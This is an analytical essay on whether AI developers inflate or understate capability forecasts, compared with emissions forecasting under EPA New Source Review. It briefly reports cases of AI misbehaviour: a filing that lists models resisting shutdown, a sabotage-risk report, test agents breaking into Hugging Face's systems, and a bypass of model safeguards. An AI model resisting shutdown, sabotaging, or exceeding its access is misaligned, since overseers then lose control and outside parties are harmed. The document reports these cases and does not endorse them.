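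But customers can test a finished model themselves, or wait a day or two for someone else to do it. The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests, gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A forecast about the next model is harder to check. It might persuade a customer to sign a long contract or put off switching to a rival, though this is plausible reasoning and not a measured effect.

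Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an obvious interest in that being true, but if he's right, customers pay for reliability, and a company gains little by telling them that its next model will be dangerous. Security buyers may be an exception, since a warning about new hacking tools also gives them a reason to buy protection.

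The argument that high forecasts attract recruits rests on assertion. Ambitious researchers presumably want to work on the strongest systems, and part of their pay is usually shares, which are worth more if the forecasts come true. Even if this is right, H remains unmeasured. Experienced recruits are also hard to fool, because many of them come from rival companies and know what an unfinished model usually looks like. High forecasts can drive staff away too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, though one resignation doesn't show which effect is larger.

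### Governments

A government that wants the best AI for its own agencies might favour the company with the most impressive forecast. The events of 2026 show that alarming capabilities get a government's attention. After the Mythos announcement, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of the largest American banks to discuss AI-related hacking, according to Dagens PS. Such attention may lead to contracts, but the meeting is not evidence that it did.

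Claiming powerful capabilities can also be expensive for a developer. *Mythos stories* (Masnick and Gellis, 2026), on the technology site Techdirt, recounts that in June the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone found a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to both. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, adds that Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing.

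Some of this hostility has little to do with forecasts. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic because the company refused to allow certain military uses. Still, for a company in Anthropic's position, the government's share of H could well be negative.

### The 99.9% score

OpenAI's claims for Astra show how a company can make a real advance look larger. ARC-AGI-3, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of simple turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and compares this with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters at the press briefing to the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

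The table mixes two test setups. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on both of the harnesses it used:

- The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000.
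- The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000.

Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it ran Astra with two changed settings, but readers who skip the footnote will think the model alone accounts for the whole jump from 7.8%. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage made the comparison without the caveat.

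OpenAI has a reasonable defence of the settings. Five weeks before the launch, it explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the history grew, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. With the settings from OpenAI's own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Scores with those settings probably do better reflect what customers get.

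If Sol's official score had risen in the same proportion, it would have been about 22%, and OpenAI could fairly have reported 99.9% against 22%, which would still be an enormous improvement. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but does not claim it is AGI. Better software also improves other companies' models. The Next Web notes that an Nvidia harness took Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level.

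The same announcement has a second example, in which OpenAI led with the more flattering of two scores. It says at the top that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Further down, it explains that the training data may have included older flaws, and that on flaws from the previous three months Astra scored 39%, against 5.5% for Sol.

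The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of the page and found five scores that had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version and the grading are still changing. Two of the edits raised scores for Anthropic's models, which fits his account better than it fits a deliberate campaign.

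Outsiders could test all of these claims on launch day because they concern a finished model, but they could not have tested a forecast that way. The announcement is relevant to forecasts only because OpenAI also uses it to declare that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The declaration appears among the sales claims and helps sell the model. But it also cost OpenAI some business, since the public version refuses advanced security work that some customers would pay for.

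### Whether the Mythos warnings were marketing

Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws at a level no earlier model had reached. It gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their systems first. OpenAI's Sam Altman compared this to a company announcing that it has built a bomb and then offering to sell you a shelter for $100 million. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports the remark and his concession that some safety concerns are legitimate and that some very dangerous models will need a different kind of release. Altman is a competitor, and his own company has faced the same charge. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* says that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019 and later released it, and that the only result was more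 curiosity about OpenAI.

The technical criticisms are more useful than the comparison with bombs. Ta Nea's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, collects several:

- Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, objected that Anthropic spent nearly $20,000 to find a 27-year-old flaw that, he said, attackers could not exploit.
- A security blog, Flying Penguin, found that Mythos's 72.4% success rate at taking control through flaws in the Firefox browser's code falls to about 4% without the two most favourable flaws. Anthropic's own system card, its report on the model's tests and risks, acknowledges this.
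- A company called AISLE reproduced one of the headline discoveries with eight freely available models, one of them tiny.
- Tom's Hardware corrected its coverage to explain that humans had reviewed only about 198 of the "thousands" of flaws.

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus adds that the Firefox tests ran with a protective layer switched off, and concludes that "we were played". The critics also note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

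The best independent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would beat a well-defended system.

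The institute had estimated in February that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. These results support a claim that Mythos was a large advance, but not the impression some coverage gave that it could bring down any system it chose.

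So the warning was partly accurate and Anthropic may have profited from it, but a profitable warning is not necessarily an overstated one. Axios points out that the large AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months ahead, so they may be warning about progress that outsiders cannot see. That is a fair reply to anyone who infers hype from motive alone, but it requires the public to trust a claim that only the company can check.

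Claims of this kind probably lose value with repetition. In remarks that Willison (2026) quotes, Amodei denies that warnings are the main reason the public dislikes AI and blames a broader loss of trust. He says that promises to cure cancer now sound like a cliché, and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered. If audiences have learned to discount what companies say, H is smaller than it was for GPT-2.

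The forecasts that are easiest to make are also too vague to trigger any duty. The Straits Times mentions Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft that AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months. Both get publicity without saying anything about their own company's next model. A developer that can get most of H this way has less reason to overstate the formal forecast that triggers the duties.

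### The law on false AI claims

American authorities have punished companies for exaggerated claims about their AI, a practice often called AI-washing. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, settled with two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 for claiming to feed its clients' data into its investment algorithms when it did not. Global Predictions paid $175,000 for falsely calling itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

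In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system removed the need for staff to take orders, though people were helping with most of them. The SEC imposed no fine. Three months later, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines made them by hand.

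These cases all concern products that did not work as the company claimed at the time. An investigator could compare what Presto's system did with the advertisement. A forecast that a model will cross a threshold next spring is neither true nor false when the company makes it. To punish the company, the authorities would have to show that it did not believe the forecast or had no reasonable basis for it, and regulators have the same difficulty with low forecasts. The SEC's fines were also tiny compared with the sums AI developers raise, though a criminal charge against a founder is a much stronger deterrent.

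The law is strictest when a company first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many predictions by listed companies from private lawsuits, for example when the company attaches meaningful warnings, but it doesn't protect predictions made in connection with an initial public offering.

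Courts give opinions some protection, but it is limited. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honestly held opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. If a company wrote that it expected its next model to automate research, while its forecasters put the chance at 20%, investors would have a decent case.

Suppose, then, that an announced crossing that never comes costs the developer an expected $60 million in lawsuits and lost credibility. It pays this only if the model falls short, so it declares if

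p × q × F + H > C + (1 − p) × $60 million.

With the earlier figures and an H of $30 million, the cutoff returns from 0.2 to 0.5. With an H of $80 million, it rises from nothing to about 0.19. The developer still overstates in that case, but no longer when it is sure of falling short.

The same liability can push companies to say more about danger, because leaving out a known risk can also mislead investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks, including models that resist being shut down. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. A lawyer would include these warnings even if the company thought them unlikely, so they are weak evidence of what it forecasts.

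Once the shares are trading, the 1995 protection generally applies again. An executive who makes an ambitious prediction on an earnings call, with suitable warnings attached, runs much less risk than one who put it in the prospectus.

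## The case that the bias is small or runs toward caution

A third view holds that the few developers under close watch would lose more if people stopped believing them than they would save with a low forecast. The calculations so far leave out most of that loss. Regulators will deal with the same company again next year, its staff may speak out, and outside testers can compare its claims with the model. If this view is right, the company has little reason to understate its forecasts and some reason to err toward caution, and most of its forecasting errors are honest mistakes.

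### What reputation adds

Call R the money a developer loses over the following years if people learn that it understated a forecast. R covers lost contracts, researchers who leave, and regulators who scrutinise everything else it files. Silence now costs p × q × (F + R). Leaving the publicity gain aside, the developer declares if

p > C / (q × (F + R)).

With the earlier C of $50 million and q of 0.2, and California's $1 million cap as F, the developer never declares if R is zero. If R is $499 million, it declares when it thinks crossing is more likely than not. That R is about 0.03% of the $1.5 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic in November, so a tiny loss of confidence could have the same effect as a fine 500 times California's cap.

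As with the publicity gain, almost any effect on investors at this scale is larger than C, so the dispute is about which effects exist.

There is little evidence that AI companies suffer much for breaking promises. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* appeared in May 2025, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next, stricter level of protection, including the tests that would give early warning, before it reached the current one, but it released the model without having published those tests. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise and that its current policy did give the capability thresholds for the next level. Obsolete concluded that breaking the policy carries no penalty except possible damage to the company's reputation. Nine months later, investors valued Anthropic at $380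 billion. Few of them had probably read the policy's revision history, which is a problem with relying on reputation as a penalty.

### Claude Opus 4

The best evidence for this view is that developers have sometimes accepted stricter safeguards without proof that a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections its policy requires for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science background make or use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

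According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out. The model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on related tasks, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from anything they had tested before.

Anthropic's earlier decision matters more for forecasting. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold to need no extra protection, but its progress suggested that later models would soon be near or over it. Anthropic then decided to apply the protections to its next top model even if it had not yet established that they were needed. A capability forecast had led the company to spend money before any test obliged it to, which is the opposite of what we would expect if developers understated their forecasts.

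Anthropic gives no total cost. It added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to run a copy. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs. It also ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. These used what Anthropic calls a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

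The public benefited to the extent that these protections made a biological attack less likely. Anthropic also benefited, because stolen weights would hurt its business and because it got to practise using the protections before they were strictly necessary. It kept costs down by applying ASL-3 only to Opus 4, not to the weaker Sonnet 4.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

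The test results would have supported a lower rating fairly well. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5, but on 15 hard virology questions it did no better than o3. Seven other experts found that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills, and that some of the agent's errors could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

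OpenAI chose High because its earlier models were already "on the cusp", and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over the threshold.

The rating made the product less useful to biologists. OpenAI tuned its filters to catch dangerous material even if that meant blocking safe uses. On a deliberately difficult test set, the filter that made the final decision caught about 84% of the dangerous material, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI planned a less restricted version for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences.

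*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers. But Fortune (2025) told readers that the new product might help them build a biological weapon. OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating, again without definitive evidence.

### GPT-6 Astra

The Astra case comes closest to a forecast, because OpenAI spoke before the model was ready for release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI based its statement on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

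By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a working attack in which Astra escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, so only the August statement was a precaution.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt ordinary customers' tasks that had nothing to do with hacking, and that interrupted tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface would simply stop.

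The rating doesn't account for all of the delay. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for stronger safeguards. Astra launched 27 days after the August statement, so the statement cannot have delayed the launch by more than that.

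Security teams gained the most from the restrictions, because OpenAI planned to extend the advanced tools to defenders next. Software users also gained if the safeguards kept those tools from criminals. Astra found two previously unknown flaws during one test, and OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers.

### What staff can report

Employees who have seen a private estimate can contradict the public one, which raises q. Suppose a company publishes a 30% chance of crossing, ten people know that its forecasters put the chance at 80%, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling a regulator. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. If the regulator acts on the report, q rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and with F + R at $500 million the developer's cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

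California's SB 53 protects some employees who report safety concerns. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, covers those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Other employees can report violations under California's older whistleblower law.

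If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Large developers must send monthly updates to anyone who uses their anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, identifies several gaps:

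- "Covered employee" could mean anyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team.
- Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, though companies often hire them to test models.
- The danger must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property in a single incident, and a cyberattack that a human directs doesn't count.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

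LawAI also found in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers. On that basis, Anthropic staff could not clearly rely on the Act, though this may have changed as training runs have grown.

A low forecast is hard to report even for an employee the law clearly protects. The ban on misleading statements in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) concerns catastrophic risk, and a forecast that a model will score 68% on a hacking test may not count as a statement about that risk. If it does, the company can still invoke the good-faith exception. An employee has a strong complaint if they saw the company publish a forecast of 30% when its forecasters believed 80%, a weak one if they saw colleagues choose convenient assumptions, and none if everyone had sincerely convinced themselves of the low figure.

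Company channels can address some of what other safeguards miss. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy that lets employees ask whether something violates its safety framework without having to make a formal accusation.

### Why a cautious rating may not mean a cautious forecast

Anthropic rated Opus 4 and OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent when the models were ready to launch, and both companies then launched them. By contrast, a forecast that triggers duties before training could delay the model itself. Even OpenAI's August statement relied on tests of an existing model.

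The companies had also built many of the safeguards by the time they gave the ratings. OpenAI had worked on biological safeguards for more than a year, and Anthropic was already developing its ASL-3 protections in October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4. If a developer has already spent $40 million of the $50 million in the running example, accepting the stricter rating costs it only another $10 million. With F + R still at $500 million, the cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The developer would then accept the stricter rating on a 15% chance of crossing, even though it has no more to lose from a damaged reputation than before. The early spending still counts in Anthropic's favour, but a company that expects to need protections soon and wants to launch on time also has a commercial reason to start early.

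A company that writes its own requirements can also adjust them to fit what it has built. On 14 May 2025, eight days before Opus 4's release, Anthropic changed a footnote so that ASL-3 no longer required protection against theft by employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change may have reflected a sincere judgement about which threats were realistic, but it made ASL-3 easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

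The wording of the rules also matters. Anthropic explains that its policy required the stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. A 20% chance of danger can be enough to require action under that rule, but not under one that applies when a company "expects" to cross the threshold. The Opus 4 rating therefore shows that Anthropic followed a cautious rule, but doesn't show that it would be as cautious under a different one.

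In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that a crossing was getting harder to rule out. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the one it would have had to publish if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic thus took on some of the work and disclosure that a crossing would have required, while keeping its "not crossed" rating.

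Honest error is easier to document than deliberate understatement, at least at Anthropic. The company's first policy had assumed it could confidently predict how capable a model would become after a sixfold increase in scale. In a 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it could not, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. It also disclosed that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A company trying to hide its weaknesses would probably not have published this. But leaving out those techniques would have lowered the scores, so an honest mistake can still err in the direction that suits the company.

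Ratings can also bring publicity. OpenAI gave the August news to Axios first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When Anthropic introduced Opus 4, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the model might help someone try to make something like COVID. If the publicity was worth more than the safeguards cost, these cases support the argument for overstating at least as well as they support the argument from reputation.

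The sample is also small and not random. All three ratings come from two companies that are watched unusually closely, and developers seldom announce that they considered a stricter rating and rejected it. Obsolete describes less careful conduct in the months before Opus 4. Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before publishing a safety report, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days.

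### Questions that divide the three views

Since these cases fit more than one explanation, the disagreement comes down to four questions:

- **Do firms in similar positions lean low?** Many other companies estimate figures that decide what they must pay or fix. If those estimates usually come out low, someone who thinks AI developers are different has to explain why.
- **Does the lean follow the money?** If firms err low when a low figure saves money and high when a high figure attracts it, incentives are probably driving the errors. If the errors fall evenly on both sides whichever figure pays, honest uncertainty is the better explanation.
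- **Can a developer tell regulators one thing and investors another?** If it can, it may understate to one and overstate to the other, and gain from both. If the two audiences compare notes, the developer has to choose one story, and the pulls partly cancel.
- **What have AI developers done so far?** Ratings of nearly finished models are only part of the record. The most direct evidence would be forecasts that developers made before training, set beside what the models could later do.

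## Pollution forecasts and emissions reports

Under a programme called New Source Review, American power plants and factories must forecast their own pollution before certain kinds of construction. If the forecast shows a large enough rise, the plant needs a permit and must install expensive pollution controls. The programme is probably the closest existing parallel to a rule that would impose duties on an AI developer based on its own forecast. One lawsuit over a single forecast lasted ten years.

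### How a plant forecasts its emissions

Congress created New Source Review in its 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. A new plant needs a permit before construction starts. An older plant needs one only before a "major modification", a change that significantly increases its emissions. For sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, a rise of 40 tons a year counts as significant. The permit requires the best available control technology, and an old plant that installs it usually emits far less than before. A plant that forecasts a rise of 41 tons can therefore face a bill of more than $100 million, which it would avoid by forecasting 39.

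The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has changed the forecasting method several times, as Judge Rogers recounts in *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2013), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. At first, a plant had to compare its current emissions with the most it could emit after the work. That left little room for judgement, but it meant treating every plant as if it would run non-stop. In 1990 another appeals court threw the method out for power plants. In 1992 EPA let power plants forecast what they would actually emit. It realised that some might deliberately underestimate to avoid the permit, so it made them track their emissions for five years afterwards.

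In 2002 EPA extended this approach to other industries as the "actual-to-projected-actual" test. The plant first works out its baseline, its annual emissions over a recent 24-month period. It then forecasts its highest annual emissions in any of the five years after the work, or ten years for some projects that add capacity. The difference is the projected rise. The plant has to use all relevant information, including its highest business forecasts and its filings with other regulators.

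The plant then leaves out any increase that the work won't cause, under what is called the "demand growth exclusion". To qualify, the plant must have been able to produce the extra emissions during the baseline period, and they must be unrelated to the project. For example, a power station might expect to burn more coal because a new factory nearby needs electricity. If the station projects a rise of 50 tons and the factory accounts for 15 of them, only 35 tons count, and the station needs no permit.

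The exclusion is fair because the law covers only increases that the modification causes. But it means the plant has to predict both how much its emissions will rise and why, and a chimney monitor can check only the amount.

The exclusion also affects how closely anyone checks the forecast later. In 2005 a court asked EPA how, without records, it would catch plants that wrongly decided their projects could not raise emissions much. EPA answered in 2007 with a rule that sets a threshold at half the significant amount, or 20 tons for sulfur dioxide. A plant that projects a rise of at least 20 tons after the exclusion must report its forecast and monitor its emissions for at least five years. If the projected rise is under 20 tons only because of the exclusion, the plant just has to keep a record. On Judge Rogers's account of the rule, a plant that projects 30 extra tons must monitor its emissions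 for five years, but one that projects 4,000 and attributes them all to demand does not have to.

### The Monroe overhaul

In 2010 the Michigan utility DTE Energy shut down a generating unit for work at Monroe, the state's largest coal-fired power plant. According to Justia's summary of *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2013), the work took 83 days, cost $65 million, and included replacing 2,000 square feet of tubing.

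The day before work began, DTE sent its forecast to the state regulator. The company expected the unit's emissions to peak in 2013, far above the baseline, but attributed the entire rise to demand.

| Pollutant | Projected rise (tons a year) | Attributed to demand | Rise that counted | Significant at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 | 40 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 3,701 | 3,701 | 0 | 40 |

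DTE needed to attribute about 99% of the rise in each pollutant to demand. If its analysts had attributed 95%, the remaining 5% would have been around 200 tons of each pollutant, five times the significant level. DTE began the work without a permit, which let it postpone some of the pollution controls it was planning for the unit.

DTE did have reasons, which the Sixth Circuit's *USA v. DTE Energy Co* (2017) sets out along with EPA's objections. DTE had projected the rise with a computer model it also used for forecasts it gave to the state's utility commission. It expected coal to be cheap compared with natural gas in 2013, which would increase demand for power from its coal plants. It had also scheduled another unit at Monroe for maintenance that year, so this one would have to make up the difference. And it said the unit had been available for more of the baseline period than it would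 need to run afterwards, so it could have produced the extra emissions without the overhaul.

EPA argued that the unit had already been running whenever it could, and that breakdowns had kept it off almost 20% of the time. DTE overhauled the unit to reduce the breakdowns, which would let it run at least 12 more days a year and produce more pollution. EPA reran DTE's model and found that DTE should have predicted a fall in demand. Judge Daughtrey, who wrote the lead opinion in 2017, found that DTE had supported its exclusion with nothing more than a claim of "business and engineering judgment".

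An honest analyst could probably have attributed some of the rise to demand and some to the overhaul. DTE chose the split that avoided the permit. A company could understate a forecast by choosing convenient assumptions in this way, but the rulings don't establish what anyone at DTE privately believed, and DTE always maintained that it had followed the rules.

### Seven years in court

EPA sued in August 2010. The district court ruled that EPA had sued too early, because emissions had not yet risen. In 2013 the Sixth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Judge Rogers described a "middle road", in which EPA could sue a company that made no forecast or broke the rules for making one, but could not "second-guess" the forecast. In a law review article, *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, Schoonover (2015) called the ruling flawed because it let EPA challenge a forecast only on narrow procedural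 grounds.

The district court read the ruling in much the same way and found for DTE again in 2014. The Sixth Circuit reversed it again in 2017, and this time each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion:

- Judge Daughtrey thought EPA could examine whether the facts supported DTE's claim about demand.
- Judge Rogers, who had written the 2013 ruling, thought DTE had met the basic requirements and should win.
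- Judge Batchelder thought EPA's case was wrong, but she considered herself bound by the 2013 ruling and voted for EPA.

After seven years, no two judges fully agreed on how closely a regulator could examine a forecast, even though the field had a written formula, a numerical limit and decades of practice. A court deciding whether an AI developer's scaling curve was reasonable would have much less guidance.

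The unit's emissions never rose above the baseline, and in 2011 and 2012 they were below it. DTE's lawyers argued in Hunton's *Industry Notches Another New Source Review Victory* (2014) that these results confirmed the forecast. In the commentary *The NSR Regulations Still Make No Sense* (2017), environmental lawyer Jaffe also objected that the Sixth Circuit had let EPA pursue a project that caused no significant increase.

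They have a point, but the unit's later emissions are poor evidence that DTE forecast well. Soon after EPA sued, the district court ordered DTE not to use the unit more than it had before the overhaul. Demand also fell after the work, though DTE had attributed the whole projected rise to growing demand. So its official forecast of no increase came true even though demand did not grow as it had predicted. Nobody can know what the unit would have emitted if DTE had been free to run it as it chose. A capability forecast could become untestable in the same way if a developer changed its training plans after predicting a dangerous model.

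DTE settled in 2020, paying a $1.8 million fine and agreeing to spend $5.5 million on replacing buses (S&P Global, 2020). The fine was less than 3% of the cost of the overhaul. The other terms were much more demanding. An EPA announcement lists pollution controls or conversion to natural gas at four other plants, and enforceable emission limits at Monroe. By then DTE had installed the controls it had postponed at the Monroe unit, so it mostly gained time there.

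### The policy on second-guessing

While DTE was asking the Supreme Court to take its case, the head of EPA told his staff to stop bringing similar cases. Pruitt (2017), in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, wrote that a plant had met its pre-construction duties if it followed the calculation and record-keeping rules, unless it made a "clear error" such as using the wrong significance level. EPA would not substitute its own judgement for the plant's, and would generally sue only if measured emissions rose significantly in the five or ten years after the work.

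Pruitt also accepted that a plant could count its own intention to keep emissions down in its forecast. A plant that expected a rise of 60 tons but planned to run fewer hours could forecast 35 tons and go ahead without a permit. This leeway is limited, because the plant controls its hours and a monitor can later show whether it kept to its plan.

In the earlier model of whether a developer declares or stays silent, Pruitt's policy cuts the chance of punishment for an unreasonable forecast almost to zero. A plant still risks punishment if emissions actually rise, because under the regulations a project that causes a significant increase is a major modification regardless of the plant's forecast. The Supreme Court declined to hear DTE's appeal, according to Earthjustice's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines Review of DTE Energy Air Pollution Case*, so the 2017 ruling stood. But Pruitt held that EPA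 didn't have to use the power that ruling gave it.

Regan (2022) withdrew the policy in a memo also titled *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements*, without giving a reason or a replacement. Zeldin (2025) reinstated it on 15 September in *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test*, arguing that plants still needed clarity because no court had resolved the questions from the DTE case. Neither memo changed the regulations.

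Morgan Lewis' *EPA Plans to Restore Policy Preventing ‘Second Guessing’ of Emissions Estimates* (2025) reports that Zeldin announced the policy at a White House roundtable on artificial intelligence, as a way to help build data centres. The law firm expects the change to give plants much more leeway to avoid the permits, and says it will benefit industry in general.

*What's New in New Source Review?* (National Law Review, 2026) describes two other developments in the same direction. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a 2020 rule that lets plants subtract a project's emission reductions from its increases when they first test whether it will raise emissions significantly. In September 2026 EPA limited how a plant's operating permit can be used to reopen earlier New Source Review decisions. A forecaster who wants a figure below 40 tons therefore has more ways to reach it, and regulators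 have fewer chances to object.

### A forecast that measurements contradicted

EES Coke Battery, a DTE subsidiary on Zug Island, near Detroit, makes fuel for steelmaking. In 2014 it asked the state for permission to burn more of the gas from its ovens. Burning the gas releases sulfur dioxide. EES Coke concluded from its own analysis that the change would not be a major modification, and the state approved it.

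By 2018 the plant was emitting over 3,200 tons of sulfur dioxide a year, compared with a baseline of under 2,100, according to the Justice Department's *Court Orders EES Coke Battery to Comply with Clean Air Act*. Planet Detroit (2025) reports that a judge found the plant's emissions in 2018 and 2019 had exceeded both its baseline and its own projection by at least 40 tons.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set the penalty in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026). Judge Drain estimated that the companies had gained about $70 million by not installing pollution controls when they should have. He multiplied that by 1.5 to deter others, which gave $105 million, then subtracted $5 million for good faith, leaving a penalty of $100 million. He also ordered the companies to apply for the permits and spend $20 million on local air quality.

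Judge Drain thought the companies had "earnestly believed" that their emissions were lawful. Their belief reduced the penalty a little but did not protect them from liability, because the Clean Air Act does not require the government to prove bad intent. California's AI law, by contrast, has a good-faith exception. The government had the emissions data, so it could win the Zug Island case without knowing what anyone at EES Coke had expected in 2014.

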